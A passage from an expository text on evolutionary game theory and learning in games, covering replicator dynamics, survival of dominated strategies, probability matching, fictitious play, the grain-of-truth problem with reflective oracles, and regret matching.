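Suppose i strictly dominates j, so that i earns more whatever the mix. Payoffs change continuously with the mix, so the gap between the two strategies' payoffs has a minimum, c > 0. The log ratio therefore rises by at least c per unit of time, and xⱼ/xᵢ shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct). Since xᵢ can't exceed 1, xⱼ goes to zero. If the gap is always 0.1 and the better strategy starts with 1% of the population, it has half after 46 units of time and 99% after 92. The better strategy must be present at the start, because under the equation a strategy that nobody plays stays at zero.

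A strategy can also do consistently worse than a mixture of others without doing consistently worse than any one of them. Suppose two strategies' payoffs alternate between 0 and 10, with one high whenever the other is low, while a third strategy always earns 4. Tossing a coin to choose between the first two gives an average payoff of 5 at every moment, so this mixture strictly dominates the steady strategy, and the replicator dynamics eliminate it. But if growth depended on the square root of the payoff, the steady strategy would win, because it would grow at 2 while the alternating ones averaged about 1.6. Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, proved that selection reliably removes strategies dominated by a mixture if growth is a convex function of payoff, meaning roughly that each extra unit of payoff adds at least as much growth as the last.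 When growth depends only on current payoffs and this condition fails, dominated strategies can survive in some games.

In most games, many strategies remain after the dominated ones are gone. If the replicator dynamics start with every strategy present and the population settles, it settles at a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise some strategy would earn more than the average there, and its share would keep growing whenever the population was nearby, so the population could not settle there. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, gives a "qualified affirmative answer" to the title's question, because populations eventually reach equilibrium in a range of settings. In other settings they never settle.

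### Rock, paper, scissors

Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported in 1996 that male side-blotched lizards in California play a version of rock-paper-scissors. Orange-throated males hold large territories and take females from blue-throated males. Yellow-throated males sneak matings in the orange males' territories, which are too large to guard. Blue-throated males guard their mates closely enough to keep yellow-throated males away. Each color does well when the color it beats is common, so the most common color kept changing.

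The replicator dynamics show when such a cycle lasts. Suppose a win pays a, a loss costs b and a tie pays nothing. Let r, p and s be the shares playing rock, paper and scissors. Adding up the growth rates of their logarithms gives

d/dt log(rps) = (a − b)[1 − 3(rp + ps + sr)].

The bracket is zero when each share is a third, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and positive otherwise. The product rps is largest at the equilibrium and falls to zero as any strategy disappears. If a win adds more to a strategy's payoff than a loss subtracts, the product rises and the population spirals in to the equilibrium. If a loss subtracts more than a win adds, the population spirals outwards and spends longer and longer near all rock, then all paper, then all scissors.

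If wins and losses are equal, the product of the strategies' shares never changes, and the population circles the equilibrium forever. Each strategy's share averages exactly a third over a full cycle. A biologist who looked only at long-run averages would think the population was in equilibrium, although it never reaches one.

### How dominated strategies survive

People change strategies too, and they need not do it in the way the replicator dynamics describe. The same equation holds if each person occasionally meets someone at random and copies that person's strategy with a probability proportional to how much better it is doing. But a person might instead consider strategies that few people use. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, proved that a broad class of such dynamics fails to eliminate strictly dominated strategies in some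 games. The dynamics need to meet only four conditions:

- small changes in payoffs or shares cause only small changes in behavior;
- whenever the population is moving, strategies with higher payoffs tend to grow faster;
- the population comes to rest only at Nash equilibria;
- away from equilibrium, if an unused strategy is the best one available, some people start using it.

Their argument starts with a game in which play never settles, such as rock-paper-scissors where a loss subtracts more than a win adds. They then add a fourth strategy, a "feeble twin" of scissors, which wins and loses against the same strategies as scissors but always gets a slightly lower payoff, so scissors strictly dominates it.

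Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −2, and the twin scores 0.1 less than scissors. Now and then, players consider one of the four strategies at random and, if it scores higher than their own, switch to it with a probability proportional to the difference. This rule produces the *Smith dynamic*. When nearly everyone plays paper, paper scores about 0, scissors 1 and the twin 0.9, so paper players switch to the twin nine times for every ten times they switch to scissors. Twin players also switch to scissors, but slowly, because they gain only 0.1. Before most of them have switched, rock becomes the best choice, then paper, and then new paper players move to scissors and the twin.

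Under pure imitation, in contrast, a rare strategy attracts few recruits because few people meet anyone who uses it. If the twin is a hundredth as common as scissors, paper players meet it a hundredth as often. New recruits therefore can't restore the twin's share relative to scissors, and it gradually dies out because its payoff is lower.

Surviving strategies can earn much less than the strategies that dominate them. In Hofbauer and Sandholm's simulations of this game under the Smith dynamic, the share of the population playing the twin keeps returning to at least 10% even when the twin earns 0.31 less than scissors, and to at least 1% when it earns 0.66 less. When people instead compare a strategy's payoff with the population's average, these limits on the payoff gap fall to 0.14 and 0.22. People who are doing badly then have less reason to switch to a slightly inferior strategy just because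 it beats their current one.

The elimination result is also fragile. In another simulation, with losses of 1.1, a slightly inferior twin survived when people used imitation with a weight of 90% and the Smith rule with a weight of 10%. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) shows that dominated strategies can survive even under imitation alone if the way people imitate favors rare strategies or common ones. For example, someone who watches ten people, lists the strategies they use and then considers each strategy on the list equally gives a rare strategy more than its share of attention.

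Dominated strategies can survive in these models only while the population's mix of strategies keeps changing. Once payoffs stop changing, even crude rules lead agents to the best strategy. Hofbauer and Sandholm accept that anyone who recognizes a dominated strategy will avoid it, but they doubt that people can always recognize one in a large and complicated game. For example, a driver choosing among hundreds of routes may never have compared two of them under the same traffic.

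### Rare mistakes and the safer equilibrium

When a game has several equilibria, the one a population reaches usually depends on where it starts. Mailath gives an example in which workers in teams of two choose high or low effort. If both choose high effort, each earns 5. A worker who chooses high effort while the other chooses low earns 0, and a worker who chooses low effort earns 3 whatever the other does. It is an equilibrium for everyone to choose high effort and also for everyone to choose low effort, and everyone prefers the first. But a worker should choose high effort only if the other is at least 60% likely to do so.

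*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) adds rare but ongoing random changes of strategy, called mutations. Suppose ten workers form teams at random and choose high or low effort. They usually choose whichever did better recently, but each makes the wrong choice 1% of the time. If everyone starts at high effort, roughly four simultaneous mistakes make low effort the better choice for everyone. Moving back to high effort takes roughly six, and four mistakes at once are about 10,000 times as likely as six. In the long run, the group therefore spends nearly all its time at low effort, even though everyone would earn more at high effort. An equilibrium is *stochastically stable* if the long-run share of time spent there does not shrink to zero as mistakes become very rare.

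The economist Peyton Young reached a similar conclusion the same year. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) reports his result that in games with two players, two strategies and two such equilibria, the safer one in this sense prevails. It also reports two objections. Glenn Ellison pointed out that the safer equilibrium can take extremely long to prevail. In the example, four of ten workers err at once about twice in a million rounds. With a hundred workers, forty would have to err at once, which would essentially never happen. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed that the result depends on which mistakes are likely. For example, high effort can prevail if workers at low effort experiment more often than workers at high effort.

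### Growth rate against expected offspring

Payoffs in these games depend only on what others do, but weather and disease also affect how many offspring an organism leaves. Suppose one type of plant leaves 3 surviving offspring in a wet year and 0.5 in a dry one, with wet and dry years equally likely, while another type always leaves 1.4. The first type leaves more on average, 1.75.

But a population multiplies from one generation to the next. Two typical years, one wet and one dry, multiply the gambling type by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is a factor of about 1.22 a year. After ten wet and ten dry years, one gambling plant has about 58 descendants and one steady plant has about 837. In general, if Gₜ is the factor by which a type multiplies in year t, its population after T years is the product of these factors. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

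(1/T) log(population) approaches E[log G]

as T grows. Selection favors the type with the highest average logarithm, for the same reason that the Kelly rule maximizes the growth of wealth. The gambling plant's higher expected number of descendants comes mostly from very unlikely runs of luck, like the overconfident traders' expected wealth.

This result depends on every plant having the same weather. Suppose instead that the danger is a grazing deer that finds some gambling plants and misses others, so each plant has its own luck. In a large population, about half the gambling plants leave 3 offspring and half leave 0.5 every year, so the type reliably multiplies by 1.75 and beats the steady type. If organisms face both kinds of risk, a type's long-run growth is calculated by averaging offspring over individual luck first, then averaging the logarithm of that result over the risk they share.

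Shared risk can therefore make organisms cautious without any of them understanding risk. *The Origin of Risk Aversion* (Zhang, Brennan and Lo, 2014) derives risk aversion from such "mindless decision-making". Suppose the members of one type all leave 2 offspring or all leave 4, with equal probability, while those of another always leave 3. The first type loses to the second because 2 × 4 is less than 3 × 3. To grow equally fast, it would need a lucky outcome of 4.5 offspring instead of 4. These organisms behave as if they maximized expected utility, with utility equal to the logarithm of the number of offspring. If the risks were independent, utility would equal the number itself.

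### Probability matching

Shared risk can also favor choosing at random. When people guess a series of outcomes that are 60% red and 40% green, many guess red about 60% of the time, which psychologists call *probability matching*. Guessing this way is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while always guessing red is right 60% of the time. Researchers have reported the same pattern in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates.

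*The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) offers an evolutionary explanation. In its example, each animal chooses once in its life between two actions, *a* and *b*. In 60% of generations, animals that choose *a* have 3 offspring and those that choose *b* have none. In the other 40%, the reverse is true. All animals in a generation face the same conditions, and offspring inherit their parent's probability *f* of choosing *a*.

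A large group with probability f multiplies by 3f when a succeeds and by 3(1 − f) when b succeeds. Its long-run growth rate is therefore

0.6 log(3f) + 0.4 log(3(1 − f)).

Apart from a constant, this is the expression that Mira maximized when she divided her money between wet and dry securities, and the best f is again 0.6. Animals that always choose a have more offspring on average, 1.8 compared with 1.56 for the matchers, but they all die childless in the first generation in which b succeeds. Their line has a 0.6% chance of lasting ten generations.

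Exact matching is best only if the wrong choice leaves no offspring. If it left 1, the best f would be 0.7, and if it left 2, animals should always choose a. They should also always choose a if each animal's luck were independent. The growth factor of a population that does so is 17.6% larger per generation than that of a matching population with shared luck, so after 50 generations it is about 3,325 times as large.

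Whether matching is irrational depends on what the animal is supposed to maximize. If the goal is to maximize expected offspring, each matcher who chooses b makes a mistake. William Cooper and the biologist Robert Kaplan called this behavior "adaptive coin-flipping" in 1982 and considered it a form of altruism, in which some individuals accept worse prospects for the good of the population.

Alan Grafen disagreed in 1999, arguing that an animal's success should be measured relative to everyone else's in the same generation, because leaving 3 offspring counts for more when others leave few. Suppose 60% of the population chooses a. When a succeeds, the average animal leaves 1.8 offspring, so an animal that chose a does 3/1.8 = 1.67 times as well as average. Since a succeeds 60% of the time, that animal's expected relative success is 1. When b succeeds, which happens 40% of the time, an animal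 that chose b does 3/1.2 = 2.5 times as well as average, so its expected relative success is also 1. No animal could do better by switching, so an animal loses nothing by choosing b.

Grafen's measure removes the appearance of altruism, but it doesn't fully explain why matching wins. In a population of matchers, a rare type that always chooses *a* has the same expected relative success as the matchers, 1, yet it is certain to die out. The logarithm distinguishes the two types because it accounts for repeated multiplication.

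It is less clear whether this model explains why people match in experiments. A wrong guess about a colored light doesn't change how many children anyone has, and the subjects do not all succeed or fail together. At most, they would be applying a habit that evolved for other problems. Rivas (2011) shows that ordinary reinforcement learning, in which people repeat what has worked, can also produce matching, so an inherited tendency to randomize is not necessary.

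People may also match because they look for patterns. Someone who found a real pattern in the colors could be right every time, and her guesses would match the frequencies exactly. *To maximize or randomize?* (2021) found in an experiment on financial decisions that people who reported finding a pattern randomized more. So did people who had taken classes in probability and statistics, which makes it less likely that matching comes only from misunderstanding the odds.

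### Choices that look inconsistent

An expected-utility maximizer's preferences are *transitive*, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must also prefer A to C, because each option's utility is a number. Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer showed in *Violations of Transitivity under Fitness Maximization* (2007) that an animal can appear to violate transitivity while maximizing its fitness, because an option it rejects now can still be valuable as insurance if it remains available later.

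Suppose a bird needs three units of food over two days to survive. Site A always provides one unit and has a 10% chance of providing two. Site B provides two units with probability 80% and otherwise nothing. Site C provides three with probability 30% and otherwise nothing. Only two of the sites are open, and the same two are open on both days. The bird's chance of surviving, if it chooses as well as possible on the second day, is:

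| Open sites | Better start | Worse start |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A: 82% | B: 80% |
| B and C | B: 70% | C: 51% |
| A and C | C: 51% | A: 37% |

The bird therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Starting at A is a good choice when B is open, because a bird with one unit can go to B the next day and will probably find the two it still needs. If C is open instead, a bird with one unit will probably die. The bird is choosing between plans for both days, and "start at A" belongs to a different plan in each pair.

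McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Houston argued in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) that adding an option can change an animal's choice between two others, even if it never takes the new one, because the food it sees now may indicate what will be available soon.

These arguments preserve the idea that the animal maximizes something, but make that idea harder to test. A biologist could explain almost any inconsistent choice by supposing that the animal expects some unobserved future. She can test the explanation by controlling that future. In the example, the bird's apparent cycle should disappear once it has learned that, whatever sites are available today, the same pair will replace them tomorrow.

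### Preferences that differ from fitness

Selection may also produce animals that want something other than fitness. Suppose two foragers share a berry patch. If they pick for x and y hours, each hour of picking yields 12 − x − y berries, and a forager's fitness is proportional to the number of berries it gets. When both want as many berries as possible, each picks for 4 hours and gets 16.

Now suppose one forager enjoys picking, as if every hour came with three extra berries, and the other can see this. The enthusiast picks for 6 hours, and the ordinary forager's best response is to pick for only 3, because the patch is now crowded. The enthusiast gets 18 berries and the ordinary forager gets 9. Two enthusiasts together pick for 5 hours each and get 10 berries each. So an enthusiast does better than an ordinary forager would with either kind of partner, getting 18 berries rather than 16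 with an ordinary partner and 10 rather than 9 with an enthusiast. Wanting only berries is a strictly dominated strategy in this contest between preferences, so by the argument about log ratios it dies out, and everyone then gets 10 berries instead of 16.

Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel proved a general version in *What to Maximize If You Must* (2007). In almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions of a player's true payoffs, some amount of distortion benefits the player by changing how opponents behave. Selection for higher true payoffs therefore does not lead the population to maximize them.

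Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya were more optimistic in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). In their model, where every preference is possible, a stable outcome must be efficient if players can observe each other's preferences. At the berry patch, ordinary foragers get 16 berries each, but two who picked for 3 hours would get 18. A new type could pick for 4 hours with an ordinary forager and 3 with its own kind, so it would never do worse than an ordinary forager and would sometimes do better. A forager who doesn't care how long she picks could behave this way. The enthusiasts' inefficient outcome is vulnerable to the same kind of newcomer.

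Both results depend on players knowing something about each other's preferences. If foragers could not tell what their partners wanted, an enthusiast would not scare anyone off the patch and would only pick for too long. Dekel and colleagues show that when players cannot observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with the true payoffs. Heifetz and colleagues find that distorted preferences can survive when others observe them imperfectly. But animals would also benefit from faking a helpful preference, so the argument applies best to preferences that are hard to fake.

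### What genes allow

All these models assume that offspring copy their parents, but sexual reproduction breaks up successful combinations of genes. The best-known example is sickle-cell disease. Everyone has two copies of the gene for part of hemoglobin, one from each parent. One sickle copy gives some protection against malaria, but two cause a severe disease. Biologists call it *heterozygote advantage* when the mixed combination is the fittest.

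Suppose that, where malaria is common, people with no sickle copy leave 85% as many children as people with one, and people with two leave none. Let q be the fraction of all copies that are sickle copies. A sickle copy succeeds only when it is paired with a normal one, so its average success is 1 − q. A normal copy's average success is 0.85(1 − q) + q. Selection stops changing the fractions when the two averages are equal, which happens when q is about 13%. At that point only 23% of people are born with the best combination, one copy of each kind, while 76% have no protection and nearly 2% have the disease.

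Further selection between these two versions of the gene cannot improve the outcome, because on average half the children of two people with the best combination do not inherit it. Patrick Moran showed in 1964 that selection can even reduce a population's average fitness when fitness depends on two genes together.

The biologist Peter Hammerstein argued in 1996 that such limits may be temporary. He compared evolution to a streetcar that makes several stops before the end of the line. For example, a mutation that put a normal and a sickle copy on the same chromosome would spread, because parents could pass on both together. But the optimal behavior must still appear among the variants, and that may take a very long time.

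### Are organisms maximizing agents?

Biologists who study behavior often ignore these genetic details. They ask what an animal would do if it were trying to maximize its fitness, then check whether it does. Grafen named this approach the *phenotypic gambit* in 1984, because biologists who use it are betting that genetics will not prevent selection from producing the behavior that maximizes fitness.

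Grafen later tried to justify the approach mathematically in his Formal Darwinism project. He described how selection changes gene frequencies, separately described an optimization problem in which an organism chooses among its possible behaviors, and proved connections between the two. For example, if every organism solves its problem, selection is not expected to change any gene's frequency, and no available alternative could spread. If some organisms do better than others, genes associated with better solutions are expected to become more common.

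Jonathan Birch argues in *Natural Selection and the Maximization of Fitness* (2016) that these connections do not establish a biologically significant principle of maximization. They describe what would be true at an optimum without showing that populations reach one. The sickle-cell example fits Grafen's framework, because a mutation that gave everyone protection would still spread, but the framework doesn't predict that the mutation will occur. Birch suggests looking for principles that hold under particular conditions, then checking whether those conditions held when a given trait evolved.

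Samir Okasha argues in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) that it can be legitimate to treat an organism as an agent with a goal, but only if the organism has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved to serve the same overall goal. An organism's genes usually all benefit from its reproduction because they are passed on in the same way, but there are exceptions. House mice can carry a block of genes called the t haplotype, which disables sperm that lack it, so a male with one copy passes it to about 90% of his offspring instead of half. It spreads this way even though males with two copies are sterile or die before birth. This block of genes therefore doesn't serve the same goal as the rest of the mouse's traits.

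Okasha's condition seems the right one to add to Birch's, and both can hold in practice. Geoffrey Parker studied dung flies, whose males fertilize more eggs the longer they mate, but with diminishing returns, and lose time they could spend looking for another female. He calculated from the rate of fertilization and the time needed to find a new mate that a male should mate for about 41 minutes. The flies he observed mated for about 36. Few of the obstacles above apply here, because each male makes this choice many times, his luck is largely independent of other males', and the best mating time depends little on what any one rival does.

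## Players who form beliefs about one another

Mira can learn about the weather by watching it, because her bets don't change it. An opponent in a game is harder to learn about. If Ann predicts Ben's move and changes her own, Ben may notice and change his, and then her prediction is out of date. Ben has the same problem with Ann. This stops at a Nash equilibrium, because each player's behavior is a best response to the other's. Whether players who try to predict each other reach one depends on what they are willing to believe about each other.

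### Counting past moves

The simplest way to predict an opponent is to count how often they have made each move. In *fictitious play*, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951, each player assumes that the opponent's next move will follow these frequencies and chooses the best response.

Consider *matching pennies*, in which Ann and Ben each show heads or tails. Ann wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds, since a player who leaned towards one side would give the other an advantage. Suppose both start with heads and repeat their last move whenever the counts are tied:

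| Round | Ben's past heads–tails | Ann shows | Ann's past heads–tails | Ben shows | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | heads | none | heads | Ann |
| 2 | 1–0 | heads | 1–0 | tails | Ben |
| 3 | 1–1 | heads | 2–0 | tails | Ben |
| 4 | 1–2 | tails | 3–0 | tails | Ann |
| 5 | 1–3 | tails | 3–1 | tails | Ann |
| 6 | 1–4 | tails | 3–2 | tails | Ann |
| 7 | 1–5 | tails | 3–3 | tails | Ann |
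| 8 | 1–6 | tails | 3–4 | heads | Ben |

Ann keeps showing tails until round 13, then shows heads for 18 rounds, then tails for 26. Her runs keep getting longer, but each is a smaller share of the rounds played so far, so the frequencies even out. After 10,000 rounds, each player has shown heads roughly 49 to 51 percent of the time. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies approach equilibrium in every two-player *zero-sum game*, where one player's gain is the other's loss, as long as each player has finitely many moves.

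But neither player has learned to predict the other. By round 10,000, Ann thinks Ben is about 50% likely to show heads, while Ben shows the same side for about 400 rounds at a time. Anyone who noticed these runs could beat him nearly every round. In *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, Foster and Young (2001) distinguish between average play that looks like equilibrium to an observer and the players' ability to forecast each other's next move.

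Outside zero-sum games, even the averages may not settle. Lloyd Shapley gave an example in 1964 that amounts to rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they tie. The only equilibrium is still to play each move a third of the time. Suppose Ann starts with rock and Ben with paper. Ann switches to scissors, then Ben switches to rock, then Ann to paper, and so on. With the same rule for ties in the counts, the successive combinations last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29 and 44 rounds. In the long run each lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before, so the latest few always make up most of the rounds played. The fraction of rounds in which Ann has played rock keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%.

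The players earn more in the cycle than in equilibrium. Because they never tie, they earn 1 between them every round, compared with an average of 2/3 in equilibrium. They would do far worse if both started with rock, because they would see identical histories, make identical moves and tie forever. Each would still play every move a third of the time, as in equilibrium, but neither would earn anything.

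### A grain of truth

A player using fictitious play misses patterns because they assume the opponent chooses each move with fixed odds. A Bayesian player can consider more complex strategies. In a repeated game, a *strategy* is a rule that gives a move, or the odds of each move, after every possible history, such as "copy whatever the other player did last time". The Bayesian player has a prior over the other's strategies and always chooses the plan with the highest expected discounted payoff.

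Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that players who form beliefs about one another eventually predict each other accurately, and that their play comes close to that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The proof assumes that players know their own payoffs, see every move, and hold beliefs compatible with the strategies actually in use. The simplest way to satisfy this last condition is for beliefs to contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that each player gives some positive probability, however small, to the other's actual strategy.

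The proof relies on beliefs merging with the truth even when the grain is small. Suppose Ann gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to Ben's actual strategy. As with Vera's losses in the market, Ann's total loss from forecasting, compared with someone who knew his strategy from the start, is at most log 1,000, or about 6.9. A mistake as large as Tom's, forecasting 50% instead of 60%, adds an average of 0.020 to this loss each round, so she can expect to make one in at most about 340 rounds, however long they play. Her forecasts of the more distant future also converge to the truth. Once both players' forecasts are nearly right, each chooses a best response to nearly what the other will do.

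Players' forecasts of one another become accurate only for situations that actually arise in play. Suppose two bakeries charge $4 a loaf, and each believes that cutting its price would start a permanent price war. Neither cuts its price, so neither finds out whether it is right. If the second bakery would have tolerated a cut, the first is giving up profit because of a false belief that more experience will not correct. The first bakery may well have given the truth some probability at the start, but a tolerant rival and a vengeful one behave identically as long as nobody cuts the price.

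Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion still holds in this case, because the bakeries' prices are the same as in an equilibrium where both really would retaliate. But even when play looks like an equilibrium, a player could sometimes do better against its actual rival. The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the play will resemble, and repeated games usually have many.

### Why the grain is hard to supply

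The theorem would explain a great deal if we could expect ordinary players to meet its condition. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example in which the players do meet it. Two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma forever. Each believes the other will cooperate until either player defects or a round the other has chosen in advance arrives, and will then defect forever. Each also allows that the other may have chosen no such round. Once either player has defected, the best response is to keep defecting, so each player only has to decide when to start, if ever. Each player's best response is therefore one of the strategies the other considered possible, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

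This no longer holds if the players also consider *tit for tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A player who has defected may now want to try cooperating again, in case the other forgives, but no strategy on the list does that. Adding tit for tat has therefore created a best response that isn't on the list.

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) showed that this problem arises in many repeated games. If players' beliefs are suitably diverse and each optimizes, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalized the result.

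Matching pennies shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a set of strategies they consider possible for the other, and three things are true:

- each can learn to predict any strategy in the set;
- changing a strategy in a simple way, such as swapping heads and tails, gives another strategy in the set;
- each player's best response is also in the set.

If Ann's best response never randomizes, the set must also contain the strategy "work out what Ann will show and show the opposite." If Ben uses it, Ann must learn to predict him and should then win nearly every round. But his strategy beats hers in every round, so the three conditions contradict each other. Randomizing doesn't remove the contradiction if, for every strategy that randomizes, the set also contains one that doesn't and that makes only moves the first had a reasonable chance of making.

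The second condition is demanding, since a player might reasonably rule out strange strategies. Norman (2022) argues in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every possible strategy. Under this weaker requirement, Bayesian players can learn an equilibrium in a class of games that includes coordination games, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on. Players who predict each other correctly in these games have no reason to change what they do, unlike in matching pennies, where the losing player always has a reason to switch.

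Foster and Young's objection applies whatever players believe and however they learn. They consider players who don't know each other's exact payoffs. Suppose the prizes in matching pennies are snacks, and Ben's snack is worth 1 to him if he wins with tails and 1.1 if he wins with heads. If losing is worth 0, he is indifferent between heads and tails only if he thinks Ann will show heads with probability exactly 11/21. If he thinks the probability is even slightly higher, he should show tails for certain.

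His forecast depends only on his initial beliefs and the moves so far. After ten rounds there are about a million possible histories, and so at most about a million possible forecasts. If his taste for the second snack could have been any number between 1 and 1.2, the chance that one of these forecasts makes him exactly indifferent is zero. The same is true in every round and for both players, so neither ever randomizes. But if both players chose definite moves and each predicted the other's, the one about to lose would switch, so at least one must be predicting badly.

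James Jordan used this version of the argument in 1993 for players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extended it to players who look ahead. In the games they describe, some player's forecasts are substantially wrong in a fraction of rounds that doesn't shrink to zero, however long play continues.

Ann could still be right about the average opponent. Of all the opponents Ben could be, given his play so far, half might show heads next. A 50% forecast would then be her best, even though the real Ben is certain to show one particular side. As with fictitious play, the equilibrium appears in an average, not in either player's actual play.

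The argument also requires players to respond to arbitrarily small differences in payoff. Ben wouldn't need to be exactly indifferent if he were willing to toss a coin whenever heads and tails had nearly equal payoffs. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* studies players who tolerate small differences in this way. Each player holds a hypothesis about the others' strategies, tests it often against their recent moves, and adopts a new one when it fails. The players only nearly optimize given their current hypotheses. A little imprecision could ruin a Bayesian in the market, but here it can help players spend most of their time close to equilibrium.

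### Strategies that include their own best responses

Leike and colleagues answered the grain-of-truth objection by constructing a large set of strategies that contains best responses to beliefs about that same set. The construction had to avoid an infinite regress. If Ann's program predicts Ben by running his program, and his program predicts Ann by running hers, neither program finishes.

A *reflective oracle* avoids the regress. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can query for answers they may be unable to compute. This one takes a program and a number p, and reports whether the program's chance of producing a given output, such as "heads", is above or below p. That program may itself query the oracle, which could lead to a paradox. For example, a program could query whether it is more likely to output heads or tails, and then output whichever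 the oracle reports is less likely.

Any definite answer about this program would be false. But a reflective oracle has to be right only when the chance of heads is strictly above or below p. If the chance is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. Here it can answer "heads" or "tails" with equal probability, so the program shows each side half the time and neither answer is wrong. The oracle has similar freedom with programs that never finish.

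A player can use the oracle to choose a best response. She estimates the expected value of each move on a scale from 0 to 1, and writes a program that outputs "heads" with probability

½ + ½(value of heads − value of tails).

She then asks whether this probability is above ½. The answer is yes if heads is better and no if tails is better. If the two are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and either move is a best response. When Ann and Ben know each other's programs and both choose this way in a single round of matching pennies, the only consistent answers are fair coin tosses, so they play the Nash equilibrium.

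The strategies that a program with access to the oracle can carry out include everything an ordinary program can do. A player can give some probability to every one of these strategies, and the best response to those beliefs is also among them. Two such players therefore each give some probability to what the other actually does.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) proved that Bayesian players with these beliefs satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions in any repeated game whose payoffs a program can compute. The earlier work had asserted this without fully proving it. The players don't need to know that their opponents are Bayesian.

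Nachbar's result does not apply to this construction because some strategies in the set randomize in a way that no deterministic strategy in the set can imitate. In round t, one of these randomizing strategies does the opposite of what the t-th program on a list of all programs would do. Every deterministic strategy in the set is on that list, so in the round matching its position it makes a move that the randomizing strategy would never make there.

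The reply to Foster and Young is weaker. Wyeth and colleagues explain that their players' payoffs must be computable, which rules out adding an arbitrary real number to each payoff, and that the oracle can make two moves exactly equal in value. This reply changes the assumptions but doesn't refute the argument. If people's tastes do vary continuously, it is unclear why they would ever be exactly indifferent.

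### Players who don't know the game

Kalai and Lehrer's players know their own payoffs. Leike and colleagues show that Bayesian players who must also discover the game can stay away from equilibrium forever, even with a grain of truth. In their example, one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always shows heads. The second player wins only a third of the time and could win every time by showing the opposite of the first player's next move. But each believes that departing from its routine will very probably bring zero reward forever, so neither tries it and, like the bakeries, neither collects the evidence that would correct its belief.

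*Thompson sampling* makes players explore. A player draws one possibility at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again, rather than weighing all the possibilities together. Leike and colleagues show that if every player does this over its set of possible environments, the probability that a given player is within any chosen margin of its best response approaches one. This holds in every game that a program can compute, even one that never repeats. The players still don't learn what would have happened after moves that nobody made.

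### The computation required

No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues construct one that is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle as close as one likes to the right answer. Their program answers a few questions roughly, then more questions more precisely, and changes earlier answers when they turn out not to fit together. Each rough answer changes only finitely many times, but the program can't detect when it has made the last change. A player who stopped after any fixed amount of computation would therefore not know how accurate its answers were.

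The players must also share one oracle, because its random answers have to be consistent across everyone's predictions. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to justify for people, though they speculate that a common culture might have a similar effect.

These results show that players with enough computing power can predict one another and still choose optimally, which the impossibility results had put in doubt. They give little reason to expect the same of bounded agents. A bounded agent can consider only strategies it can evaluate, and finding the best response to a set of strategies usually takes more computing power than carrying out any one of them. If Ann and Ben are equally limited, each one's best response is likely to be too complicated for the other to have considered. If they settle for something simpler, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem no longer applies.

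## Players who respond to their own payoffs

Ann and Ben could adjust to how well their own moves have done instead of trying to predict each other. This takes far less computation, because each player needs to know only what their own moves earned and what other moves would have earned. Such rules reliably lead to a form of equilibrium, but usually not to a Nash equilibrium.

### Regret matching

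In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), the economists Hart and Mas-Colell proposed a rule called *regret matching*. Ordinary regret compares a player's total with what one fixed move would have earned. Regret matching uses a finer comparison, for example how much more Ann would have earned if she had played scissors every time she played rock. After each round, she compares the move she just played with each alternative in this way. She switches to a better alternative with a probability proportional to her regret for not having played it, and otherwise repeats her move.

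In Shapley's version of rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1 and a loss or a tie scores 0. Suppose Ann has played rock in six of the first ten rounds, including the tenth. In those six rounds, Ben played paper three times, rock twice and scissors once.

| Move in those six rounds | Points | Average regret over ten rounds | Chance of playing it next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock (her actual move) | 1 | – | 94% |
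| Scissors | 3 | 0.2 | 4% |
| Paper | 2 | 0.1 | 2% |

Ann's chance of switching to each move is her regret for that move divided by a constant, here 5. The constant must be large enough to leave some chance that she repeats her last move. Ann doesn't predict Ben's next move or know his payoffs, and she sometimes switches to a move that is better than rock but not the best.

Her tendency to repeat moves is essential. In the earlier example, drivers from London and Paris met on an island lane, one keeping left and the other right. If both switched sides after every collision, they would collide forever. If each sometimes kept to the same side, eventually only one would switch, and they would pass safely from then on.

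### Traffic lights and correlated equilibrium

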